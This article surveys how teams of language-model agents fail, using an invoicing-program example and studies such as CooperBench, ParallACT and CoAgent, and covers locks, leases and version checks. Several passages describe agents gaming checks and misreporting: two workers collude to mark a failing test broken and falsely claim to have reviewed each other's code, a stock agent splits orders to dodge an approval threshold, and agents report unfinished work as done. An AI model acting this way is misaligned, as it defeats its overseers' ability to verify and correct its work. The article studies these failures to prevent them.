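# Collusion, sabotage and premature consensus in teams of AI agents, and how hierarchies, quorums and arbiters deal with them

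## How teams of AI agents work and where they fail

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that work on one task and can affect each other's work. Such teams write software, search the literature for researchers and pass customers' requests from one specialist agent to the next. Several agents can do more than one in the same time because they work in parallel, and one member may catch another's mistake. But a team can produce a bad result even when every member is good at its own job. Members repeat or overwrite each other's work. A few may cooperate on something nobody asked for, or the whole group may settle on a wrong answer and report it with confidence.

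### The parts of a team

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions such as editing a file or running a command, and feeds the results back as new input. Words like "goal" and "plan" describe how an agent behaves, without implying anything about what goes on inside the model.

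Two agents form a team once one of them can affect what the other does or knows, whether through a direct message or a folder that both can edit. The agents can be copies of the same model with the same instructions. Each copy has its own context, which is the text the model processes to produce its next output, so one copy doesn't know what another has read until it receives that information.

Suppose a team of AI agents maintains a small shop's invoicing program, and the owner wants to add discounts, refunds and prices in foreign currencies. A planner divides the work, giving one feature to each of three workers. A reviewer reads each finished change, runs the tests and merges the change into the main version if they pass. The agents write to each other in a message channel. They also have shared state, which is anything that more than one of them can read or change. Here it consists of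 the code, the tests and a task list. Finally, the team needs a rule for producing one result. For code, the product is whatever the reviewer merges. For a disputed question, the planner asks all three workers and takes the majority answer.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, calls this layout a centralised orchestrator (planner) with specialised delegates. The planner is its weak point, because the workers generally cannot see the whole task and a bad division of the work spoils everything downstream. The report also describes two other layouts. In a collaborative swarm, agents discuss a common problem with nobody in charge, which exposes them to groupthink. In a distributed task force, each agent has a standing job, such as payroll or IT support, and deals with the others when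 their jobs overlap. Real teams mix these layouts. The invoicing team has a planner, but it behaves like a swarm whenever the three workers discuss a question.

Software is the natural example of agents working in teams for now. Few of the companies Gradient Institute consulted for its 2026 report connected agents to each other on purpose. The exception was coding tools, some of which already launch several worker agents in parallel.

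### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The best-known classification of multi-agent failures is in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible did not want.

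Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate, because the goal often has several good solutions that do not fit together. Driving on either the left or the right is safe, for example, provided everyone picks the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, the failure rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams fail, but the experiment does show that two agents can block the road even when each follows a sound rule.

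The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. One of its examples is GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the fifteen models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. The standard example of collusion is a market, where customers depend on sellers competing. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose in places with competing stations, which the report describes as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

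Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Agents with identical goals can solve it by having one announce what it will do and the rest follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. This is the theoretical case for having a planner. Hammond and colleagues forecast that conflict and collusion, however, may get worse with capability. Their reasoning, which is hard to fault, is that a more capable agent is also better at pursuing the goal that causes the problem.

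The division sorts failures by the agents' goals and treats those that come from incompetence or vulnerability separately, under a list of risk factors. This leaves a gap for teams. Suppose the three workers share a goal, cooperate exactly as their owner intended and agree on a wrong answer. This is neither conflict nor collusion, and it is odd to call it miscoordination when they coordinated well. For a team with one owner and one task, it is more useful to ask what caused the failure, because a remedy has to act on the cause.

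### Three ways to spoil the work of capable agents

Whether a team of agents fails may depend more on how its members interact than on whether one of them makes a mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It compares 500 debates that ended correctly with a larger set that ended wrongly. In each debate, agents answered a question, read each other's answers and could revise their own. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, while coordination failures appeared in 14% of the successful debates and 53% of the failed ones. A language model assigned the labels, and the agents ran on open-weight models, several of them small. Some of the paper's other contrasts are close to circular, since a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to recover from an error, but the equal rate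 of reasoning errors does not have that problem.

One cause is that members do not know what the others are doing. In the invoicing program, an existing function returns the price of an item. The discount worker leaves that function unchanged and subtracts the discount later, at checkout. The refund worker assumes the function returns what the customer paid, which was true when the work began. Both features pass their tests, but a customer who buys a $100 coat at 20% off pays $80 and receives $100 for returning it. Each worker made a defensible choice, and the reviewer, who checked one change at a time, had no test that combined a discount with a refund. CooperBench, a benchmark in which coding agents add separate features to the same program, measures such failures.

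Messages between agents help less than one might hope, because an accurate message can still be misread. The discount worker could write "discounts done, prices unchanged", which is true of the function, and the refund worker could think it refers to what customers pay. A person might ask what the message meant, but language models often make a plausible guess instead. The 2026 Gradient Institute report gives a made-up but recognisable example in which a company chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request for a flight to Sydney. The request doesn't include a departure city or fare class, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

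Teams can also fail because some members pursue something other than the team's goal, even without malice. Suppose the planner ranks workers by how many changes they get merged, and a slow, strict test keeps rejecting the work of both the refund worker and the currency worker. They agree in the message channel to mark the test as broken, and each tells the reviewer that it has checked the other's code. Both do well by the planner's measure, but the shop gets a program with its safety check switched off. A single worker who disabled the test would do the same damage, but there would be no agreement in the channel to discover.

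The 2025 Gradient Institute report describes a similar scenario in which the agents are rivals rather than allies. One agent's job is to keep products in stock, and another's is to limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The cash agent requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Neither agent is incompetent, and a more competent pair would probably do more harm.

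The remaining cause is that members influence each other's judgement. Suppose the planner asks whether the program should round tax on each line of an invoice or once, on the total. With three items at $1.04 each and a 10% tax, rounding each line gives 30 cents of tax and rounding the total gives 31. The owner's requirements call for rounding the total. The currency worker answers first and argues fluently, but wrongly, for rounding each line. The refund worker had the right answer but switches after reading the argument. The discount worker sees two votes for rounding each line and agrees. The planner records a unanimous decision. In this case the workers knew what the others were doing, and they would have done better to answer before finding out.

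According to Gradient Institute, this happens because developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and the models then behave the same way with other agents. Each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on those that still disagree. Agents can also influence each other through shared state, without any argument. This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A Claude model that was asked to look up the list created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to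 find.

### What risk analysts call these failures

Gradient Institute wrote both reports, with funding from the Australian government, for organisations that have to decide whether to deploy agents. The reports therefore distinguish a failure mode, which is a specific way the system can go wrong, from a risk, which is a failure mode together with its likelihood and the harm it would do. The 2026 report adds risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves, such as letting agents hand over work in free-form text. It also separates controls that prevent a failure from controls that detect one and limit the damage. The 2025 report names six failure modes, all of which can occur in the invoicing team.

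| Failure mode in the 2025 report | In the invoicing team | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent communication failure | "Prices unchanged" means one thing to the sender and another to the reader | Members do not know what the others are doing |
| Deficient theory of mind (a poor model of what others know or need) | The discount worker never mentions its design, though the refund worker depends on it | Members do not know what the others are doing |
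| Mixed motive dynamics | Two workers disable a test to get their changes merged | Members pursue something else |
| Conformity bias | A worker drops the right answer on rounding because another worker disagrees | Members influence each other's judgement |
| Cascading reliability failure | The planner misreads the request and three workers build on the misreading | Members influence each other's judgement |
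| Monoculture collapse | All the workers run on one model and make the same mistake separately | None of the three |

The last row does not fit because its workers make the same mistake separately, without affecting each other. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same questions, because the workers are alike. The harm comes when the planner counts their agreement as confirmation.

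The 2026 report regroups the list. It puts communication failures under miscoordination, and cascades and false consensus under "propagation and contagion". It introduces strategic failures, including collusion, only for agents that belong to different organisations. That placement is a little too neat, even though the report allows an "organisation" to be as small as a single team. The stock agent and the cash agent of 2025 worked for the same company, and Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with a common goal can also collude if that goal is not the one their owner intended.

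### The same wrong answer, from different causes

If the refund worker and the currency worker both wrongly tell the planner to round tax on each line, the planner cannot tell from their answers alone why they match. The workers may have made the same mistake separately, because they run on the same model and neither opened the owner's requirements (correlated errors). One may have copied the other (conformity). Or they may have agreed to give the wrong answer because both have already written code that rounds each line, and the right answer would mean rewriting it (collusion). A control that works on one of these problems can be useless against another.

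Gradient Institute recommends mixing models and prompts to reduce correlated errors, but better evidence may help more. When Pitre and colleagues let agents look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. To reduce conformity, the planner can hide the answers until every worker has committed to one, change the order in which workers speak, or assign one of them to object. These measures do little against collusion, because workers that have already agreed on an answer will give it even in a secret ballot, whether or not they run on the same model. Collusion calls for controls on how workers make such agreements, such as logging their messages and written reasoning, or replacing free-form messages with fixed forms that leave less room to arrange an answer.

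The AI Village had a safeguard that did not match its failure. Its agents came from different companies, which is the standard protection against correlated errors, but the phantom list still spread because they took each other's word for it. A note on the file recording who had made it, and from what, would have suited the problem better.

The planner can narrow down the cause by putting the question to fresh copies of the two workers, separately and without the earlier messages. If the wrong answer comes back, the likely cause is the model or the material it worked from. If it doesn't, the cause was something that passed between the workers, and the message log may show whether one persuaded the other or they made a deal. This test can still mislead. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the other will choose as it does, and act on that.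 Two copies of one model, each with the same reason to avoid a rewrite, could therefore arrive at the same convenient answer without communicating.

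## Duplicated work and broken agreements

Agents with the same goal can still do a job twice or wipe out each other's work. Suppose the invoicing team's discount worker and currency worker both need a function that rounds an amount of money, and the program doesn't have one. Each writes its own in a separate copy of the code, without seeing the other's. The reviewer then receives two rounding functions. If they have different names, both stay in the program and may round differently. If they have the same name, only one can stay, and the feature that relied on the other may break.

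Human programmers have the same problem, and most of them manage it with Git, a program that records changes to code and combines them. Git treats each worker's changes as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. It can combine two patches automatically when they touch different parts of a file. If both change the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict and somebody has to choose. But Git only compares text, so two patches can merge without conflict and still produce a broken program, like the shop that refunds $100 for an $80 coat.

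### Two agents, two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of agents avoid these problems. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of a version of a library's code and two features to add to it. The features are small, at about 52 changed lines on average, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the features can coexist. They chose features that affect the same logic, and in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

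Each agent receives one feature and works in a container, a sealed-off copy of the code and tools. It cannot see its partner's files or feature description, but it can send messages, which appear in the partner's next prompt. Both agents are told that the evaluation will merge their work and that they must prevent conflicts. When they finish, an evaluation program merges their patches with a standard Git merge. If that fails, it tries keeping both versions of the disputed lines, then uses a small language model that can fix trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent attempts both features.

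A single GPT-5 agent completed 315 of the 652 tasks (48%), but a pair completed only 183 (28%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 (47%) and 168 (26%). Khatua and colleagues summarise this as a 25% success rate for pairs, slightly below what their counts give and around half that of one agent. MiniMax-M2, which came third when working alone, lost the most, falling from 236 to 91. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Easy tasks probably leave an agent with effort to spare for coordination, while single agents also fail at the hardest ones, so pairs can't do much worse.

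On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds its own feature, some decline is expected because more features can fail. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, all of them would work about 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates for three and four agents are well below that, so extra features alone don't explain the decline. However, the sample is small, and the tasks came from only three sets of features, on which pairs of agents did far better than usual.

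### Agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build

Messages between agents clearly reduced merge conflicts for most models but hardly changed the success rate. When Khatua and colleagues ran the tasks again without the message tool, success averaged 17.6% over five models, compared with 17.1% with messages, even though agents with the tool spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

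The merging method is part of the explanation. With plain Git, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. When the evaluation program could also keep both versions of disputed lines, the rates were 26.7% without messages and 26.6% with them. On balance, the messages gave no benefit beyond what this simple merging rule provides.

The rest of the explanation is that, in their messages, the agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but often neglected to agree on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues call these spatial and semantic coordination. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city, in Jinja, a library for filling in templates. One agent was adding an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The other was adding an option to reverse the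 order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

The two agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers and who would go first. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off by default, but the second never confirmed this. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its own patch, and it reported the first agent's option as on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the run failed. A one-line message with the exact setting would probably have prevented the failure.

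When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. The difference appeared in seven of eight difficulty bands, so agents planning more on easy tasks doesn't fully explain it. However, Khatua and colleagues did not assign some agents to plan first, and an agent that understands its task better may be more likely both to plan and to avoid interfering with its partner's work. The comparison also measures only conflicts, which messages were already good at reducing. A plan for the Jinja function would have saved the run only if it had included the default setting and the partner had used that setting.

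### Expectation, commitment and communication failures

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by why the pair failed. In 42% of the runs the cause was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work were not happening. In one example, an agent announced that it would edit a file and call a function its partner was writing. The partner announced exactly where it would insert the supporting code. The first agent then wrote its own part as though the partner's code would never arrive, and the merge failed.

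Another 32% were commitment failures, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function. It later reported the check as complete, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. The remaining 26% were communication failures. In one, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both agents continued on assumptions that might not match.

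These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to rank the causes with much confidence. The examples are more useful than the ranking because they show how agents duplicate or overwrite each other's work even when they communicate. In one run, an agent wrote a pattern for recognising identifiers in curly braces and warned its partner, partly in capital letters, not to add the same thing. The partner added it anyway, without the braces, and the merged program kept the wrong version. In another run, one agent added two functions to a file while its partner rewrote the surrounding code. Git reported no conflicts, but the merged file was missing both functions.

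Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, because developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, in case users are trying to mislead them. An agent can check little of what a partner in a separate container tells it. The commitment failures suggest that this wariness is often justified, so making promises easier to check seems a better remedy than making agents more trusting. For example, an agent can paste the exact first line of the function it has written, and a written task contract can specify such details before the work starts.

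### The benchmark with newer models

All these runs used models from 2025. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, reran the full set with GPT-5.5. A single agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and a pair on 51%, so the gap seems to have almost disappeared. But these pairs also had a shared Git repository, through which each agent could fetch its partner's code while working. This caused a new failure in 32% of the pairs, where the agents copied from each other until both had identical patches with only one feature left. Teams in which a lead agent merged the work succeeded on 61% of tasks.

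In a follow-up by CooperBench (2026) on 50 of the tasks, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents without a shared repository succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 51% for a single agent, which is close to the old result for GPT-5. With a shared repository, pairs reached 56%. The project puts the noise in such small tests at about seven percentage points either way. Under a different harness, pairs with shared Git reached 42% and the single agent 56%. It is unclear whether sharing code closes the gap completely, but pairs that didn't share it did much worse than a single agent.

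The follow-up also found that in 22 of 50 tasks, teams with a lead agent produced code that merged without a conflict but did not work. One cause was that both agents had written the same helper function differently, as happened with the invoicing team's two rounding functions.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides another check, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. A single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using the Relic system 28. Relic lets agents propose rules after something has gone wrong, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes a shared function, and the harness enforces the rules the team adopts. The model and tasks were the same in all three conditions, so the fall from 26 to 13 is good evidence that the problem outlasted the models of 2025. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much.

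On the full benchmark, Du and colleagues report a success rate of 79.1% for Relic and 59.1% for released runs of pairs with shared Git. The gap may partly reflect the models, since Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other pairs on GPT-5.5. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because they judged that the hidden tests required behaviour that the task descriptions omitted or left unclear. They applied the exclusions to every system, but they carried out the audit while running their own system. If the audit is right, some failures in CooperBench are due to bad tests, for both single agents and pairs.

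### Two owners and one codebase

Unlike the agents in CooperBench, those in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) don't know by default that they have a partner. Two programmers separately send their own agents to work on the same code. The paper's benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks of two kinds. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both agents must change the same code, and merging two solutions that work separately produces a program that fails, although a joint solution exists. For example, one agent might be asked to make sorting ignore capitalization and the other to allow descending order, and both replace the same line. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces of code must work together. They fail if, for example, one agent's function returns a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary.

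On 85 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the contradictory ones when a single agent had both requests, but 16% when two agents had one request each and worked in parallel, unaware of each other. On complementary tasks, the rate fell from 86% to 57%. Six combinations of harness and open-weight model showed the same pattern, with the average falling from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. A lack of coding skill cannot explain this. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents use the hidden tests to correct their work, a single Opus agent solved 98% of contradictory tasks, while two agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%.

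When the agents were told about each other, their success rate on contradictory tasks rose to 26%, but the rise could be due to chance. The best of four message arrangements reached 32% on these tasks and used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single agent. The same arrangement reached 77% on complementary tasks.

The agents' conversations were better than one might expect from CooperBench. In 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code they both needed to change, and in 59% they agreed on specific names or on who would edit what. But agents mostly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their turns. They never read about a third of the messages, and read only about a fifth before they started editing. Even a correct agreement could fail because each agent left the merging to the other. On complementary tasks,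 the most common problem was again about what to build. In 53% of failures, the code merged but the two halves did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that remembering to look also mattered in an experiment without code. Coordination depended mainly on whether agents wrote to a shared store, and then on whether they looked again after their partner had written. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its trials, but a model from Google's Pro tier never did, so using a strong model evidently doesn't guarantee coordination.

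Mediratta and colleagues came closest to closing the gap by giving each Opus agent its partner's full request and telling the pair to solve both. The success rate rose to 56% on contradictory tasks and 83% on complementary ones. Most pairs on contradictory tasks then named one agent as the owner of the disputed code, and runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which works but leaves little reason to have a second agent.

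### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap has narrowed for pairs that can see each other's code while they work, but there is no good evidence that it has narrowed for pairs that can only exchange messages or can't communicate at all.

| Experiment | Model | One agent | Two agents in parallel | Conditions for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, 652 tasks | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | Separate copies, messages |
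| CooperBench, 50 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 51% | 27% | No shared Git |
| CooperBench, full set | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | Shared Git |
| Du and colleagues, 47 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | Ordinary CooperBench pair |
| Mediratta and colleagues, contradictory tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% | Unaware of each other |
| Mediratta and colleagues, complementary tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% | Unaware of each other |

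The two middle columns can be compared within a row, where the model and the tasks are the same, but comparing figures down a column is risky. The 28% and 16% figures don't establish that Claude Opus 4.8 is a worse teammate than GPT-5. Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory tasks whose separate solutions can't simply be merged, whereas nearly a quarter of CooperBench tasks have reference solutions that don't conflict. Their agents also started without knowing about each other. The two studies handle messages differently too, since CooperBench puts each message straight into the partner's next prompt, while agents in ParallACT have to check for them.

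The GPT-5.5 reruns also differ from the original experiment. When patches conflicted, Khatua and colleagues tried to rescue both, but the May report describes keeping only the first agent's patch, which normally lacks the second feature. If the 50-task test also used this harsher rule, the 27% may understate how well GPT-5.5 agents cooperate. Both benchmarks contain tasks chosen because the work overlaps, so they measure how agents handle overlap but don't show how often it occurs in ordinary projects.

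### Taking turns

Having agents take turns, so that the second starts from the first one's finished code, improves results but doesn't eliminate overwriting. In experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, it raised the success rate of Opus pairs on contradictory tasks from 16% with parallel work to 54%, using almost the same number of tokens. The second agent still substantially overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on such tasks. In sequential runs with overwriting, the tests for the first agent's request passed only 37% of the time, compared with 73% in the other sequential runs.

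Showing agents the history of earlier edits increased overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that when agents know code is somebody's recent edit, they often compare it with their own request, find that it doesn't match and replace it as a failed attempt. Without the history, the same code looks like part of the program, and agents are more inclined to build on it.

A more promising idea is to hand over a test along with the code. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a series of small experiments with GPT-5.5, the first agent left a runnable check of its feature, and the second had to keep that check passing while adding its own feature. On 14 tightly connected tasks where second agents had often broken the first feature, the number of successes rose from 5 to 8. On 14 other tasks without such breakages, it fell from 9 to 8, so the check does not help in all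 cases. These results come from single runs on few tasks and could easily mislead.

The same project looked for features that a single agent got right and a team got wrong. It found them in 7 of 28 tasks when agents worked in parallel and in none when they took turns. Taking turns makes agents wait, which may be acceptable with two agents, but in a queue of a hundred the last one waits for 99 others to finish. A lease, which is a temporary claim on one piece of work, can stop two agents from starting the same job without making everyone else wait.

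## Conflicting changes to shared state, and how locks and separate workspaces limit them

Even agents with different jobs often use the same files, databases and notes. While one agent is working, another may change something the first has already read. Databases have the same problem, and most of the remedies for agents come from database design. Agents are harder to protect because they may spend minutes between reading a file and changing it, while a database operation usually takes milliseconds. This gives other agents far more time to interfere.

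### Lost updates, stale reads and semantic conflicts

Suppose the invoicing team keeps its settings in one file, currently at version 7. The currency worker and the discount worker both read version 7. The currency worker adds a list of accepted currencies and saves the file as version 8. The discount worker then adds a maximum discount to its copy of version 7 and saves that as version 9, which erases the list of currencies. This is called a lost update. Neither worker gets an error message, because saving a file normally replaces what was there. *S-Bus* (2026) presents a system for coordinating agents' shared data. In one of its tests, four agents wrote to the same entry at once and silently overwrote each other's data in all 20 trials. The test made collisions almost certain, so it gives little evidence of how often they happen in practice.

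An agent can also act on outdated information when no two agents write to the same place. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs a company's online services. A faulty update had put a bad software version on three services, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, a trial copy that later receives a small share of customer traffic. A listed the faulty services before the canary existed. B checked which version the service was running before A had repaired it, and built the canary from that bad version. A then repaired only the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still faulty and would have caused trouble only once customers reached it.

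If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right version. Either B would have copied the service after A repaired it, or A would have found the canary and repaired it too. A parallel run is serializable if its result matches what the agents would have produced by taking turns in some order. This run wasn't serializable, even though each agent changed only its own objects. Giving agents different files to edit therefore doesn't protect them from stale reads.

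In a semantic conflict, two changes are compatible as text but not in meaning. Suppose the invoicing program has a function that waits a given number of seconds before retrying a failed card payment. One worker changes the unit to milliseconds and updates every call to the function it can find. Meanwhile, another worker writes a new file that calls the function with 30, meaning 30 seconds. The workers have changed different files, so Git merges their work without reporting a conflict, and the program now retries after 0.03 seconds. A stale read caused this error, but semantic conflicts can also occur when two agents make incompatible choices about something that neither has written yet.

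### False entries in shared notes

Shared notes can mislead a team even when nobody overwrites anything. If the refund worker writes "the tax office requires rounding on each line", the other workers may rely on this claim without checking it, as the agents in the AI Village did with the contact list that didn't exist.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that a falsehood can enter the shared memory and reach the final answer under each of three safeguards: accepting a note only if a second source agrees, only if it is consistent with the existing notes, or only if it comes from a trusted source. Whether a claim was accepted depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true. Stopping agents from writing to the memory didn't help much either. Where agents shared everything, doing so removed most contributions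 from agents running on one family of closed models, but at most one false entry.

Cleaning up afterwards may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes research on "memory contagion", in which a biased evaluation of past work stays in memory and influences later agents. The research found no safe level of contamination, even with an ideal process for condensing the stored records.

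*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a memory service that records where each entry came from, limits who can read it and marks it as inactive when a newer entry replaces it. If the refund worker's note turns out to be false, the planner can find out who wrote it and which later notes relied on it. Somebody still has to notice the error first, because recording a note's source does not ensure that the note is true.

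### Locks and leases

A lock reserves a file or database entry for one agent until the agent releases it. In two-phase locking, a standard database method, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads, so others can read it but not change it. It takes an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps all its locks until it has finished. This prevents lost updates and stale reads. With these locks, A could not have repaired the service in the Kubernetes example while B was still relying on its old version.

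Locks make agents wait and sometimes cause a deadlock, in which each agent has locked something the other needs. Agents are especially prone to deadlocks because they tend to read widely before they start, for instance by searching an entire code repository, and so lock far more than they end up using. Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks, in which one task came from an existing benchmark and the other was designed to interfere with it. With locks, the agents averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns. The coding-tool company Cursor also had trouble with locks in its teams of agents.

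Locks work better when an agent needs one thing for a short time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compared locking with other methods in 900 sessions of GPT-4o and recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate. In its system, an agent requests the lock before reading, and if it doesn't get the lock, it drops the operation before doing much work.

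If an agent crashes while holding a lock, it also blocks other agents from using the file. A lease solves this by expiring after a set time unless the agent renews it. But if the lease is too short, a second agent may start while a slow one is still working, and if it is too long, other agents are kept waiting long after a crash.

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested leases in a simulation using grite, Sarkar's open-source system for coordinating coding agents. When 32 agents chose tasks from a common pool without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated an already finished task. Leases alone reduced this only to 64%, because they stop two agents from doing a task at the same time but don't show the next agent that it is finished. When agents also checked a shared record of finished tasks, duplication fell to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round rose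 from 2.33 to 8.00. Conflicting edits fell from 410 without coordination to 138 with leases and 48 with leases plus the shared record.

The simulated agents were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units of work. The result of zero was nearly guaranteed, since the programs always checked the record and skipped whatever was on it. Leases in grite are advisory, so agents can ignore them, and Sarkar has not yet measured how often real agents would. Mediratta and colleagues found that coding agents often miss each other's messages, so some would probably fail to check the record too. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, leases alone raised the number of repeated tasks from 36 to 180 and conflicting edits from 104 to 192. Agents therefore need to know which tasks are finished as well as which are taken.

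### Checking versions before accepting a change

A system can also prevent lost updates without locks by letting agents work freely and checking for conflicting changes when they save. In the settings example, the discount worker would have to state that its change was based on version 7. The system would reject the change because the file is now at version 8, and the worker could then add its maximum discount to the new version, keeping the list of currencies.

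To prevent stale reads, the system must also check the files that the agent read but did not change. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which does this for coding agents in a shared workspace. STORM records which version of each file an agent has read, and accepts a change only if none of those files has changed since. If it rejects a change, it sends the agent the current text of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed since the agent read them. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

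Liu and colleagues tested STORM by having agents write the code for 16 Python libraries from skeletons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a planner and four workers passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 66.4% for a single agent, but cost about twice as much per percentage point of all tests passed. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's average was slightly below a single agent's, although it passed more tests in total because it did better on large libraries.

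Methods differ in how much work an agent must redo after a rejection. STORM rejects a single change, and the agent keeps everything it has learned. In the classic database version of this method, an agent whose information is out of date starts over. When Lyu and colleagues tried this, agents restarted 0.95 times per trial, used 1.83 times as many tokens as agents taking turns, and took longer overall. In the Kubernetes example, B had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict, and B had to discard about 32 seconds of work.

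Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide whether the change matters. After A repaired the service, B learned that the version had changed and corrected the canary in one step, without rebuilding it.

| Method tested by Lyu and colleagues | Average speed compared with taking turns | Time in the Kubernetes example | Canary's version |
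|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1.00× | 50.2 seconds | Right |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 seconds | Wrong |
| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 seconds | Right |
| Check, then restart on conflict | 0.93× | 63.7 seconds | Right |
| Notify and repair | 1.4× | 32.8 seconds | Right |

Uncoordinated agents were the fastest on average, but only 13% of their trials ended in a valid result. Notifying agents kept most of that speed and came within about 5% of the correctness of taking turns. The remaining errors came from 5 trials in 100 in which an agent wrongly dismissed a notification as unimportant. The researchers tested their own system on a small set of tasks with one inexpensive model. CoAgent also requires a way to undo each change, which is possible for a software version but not for an email a customer has already read.

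*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three checks: whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, and whether the condition for the agent's action still holds. Before refunding $80, for example, the refund worker needs to know that the customer paid $80 and has not already had a refund. A change to the customer's phone number makes the worker's information stale but doesn't make the refund wrong. Checking only the condition avoids needless rejections, but someone has to specify the correct condition in advance.

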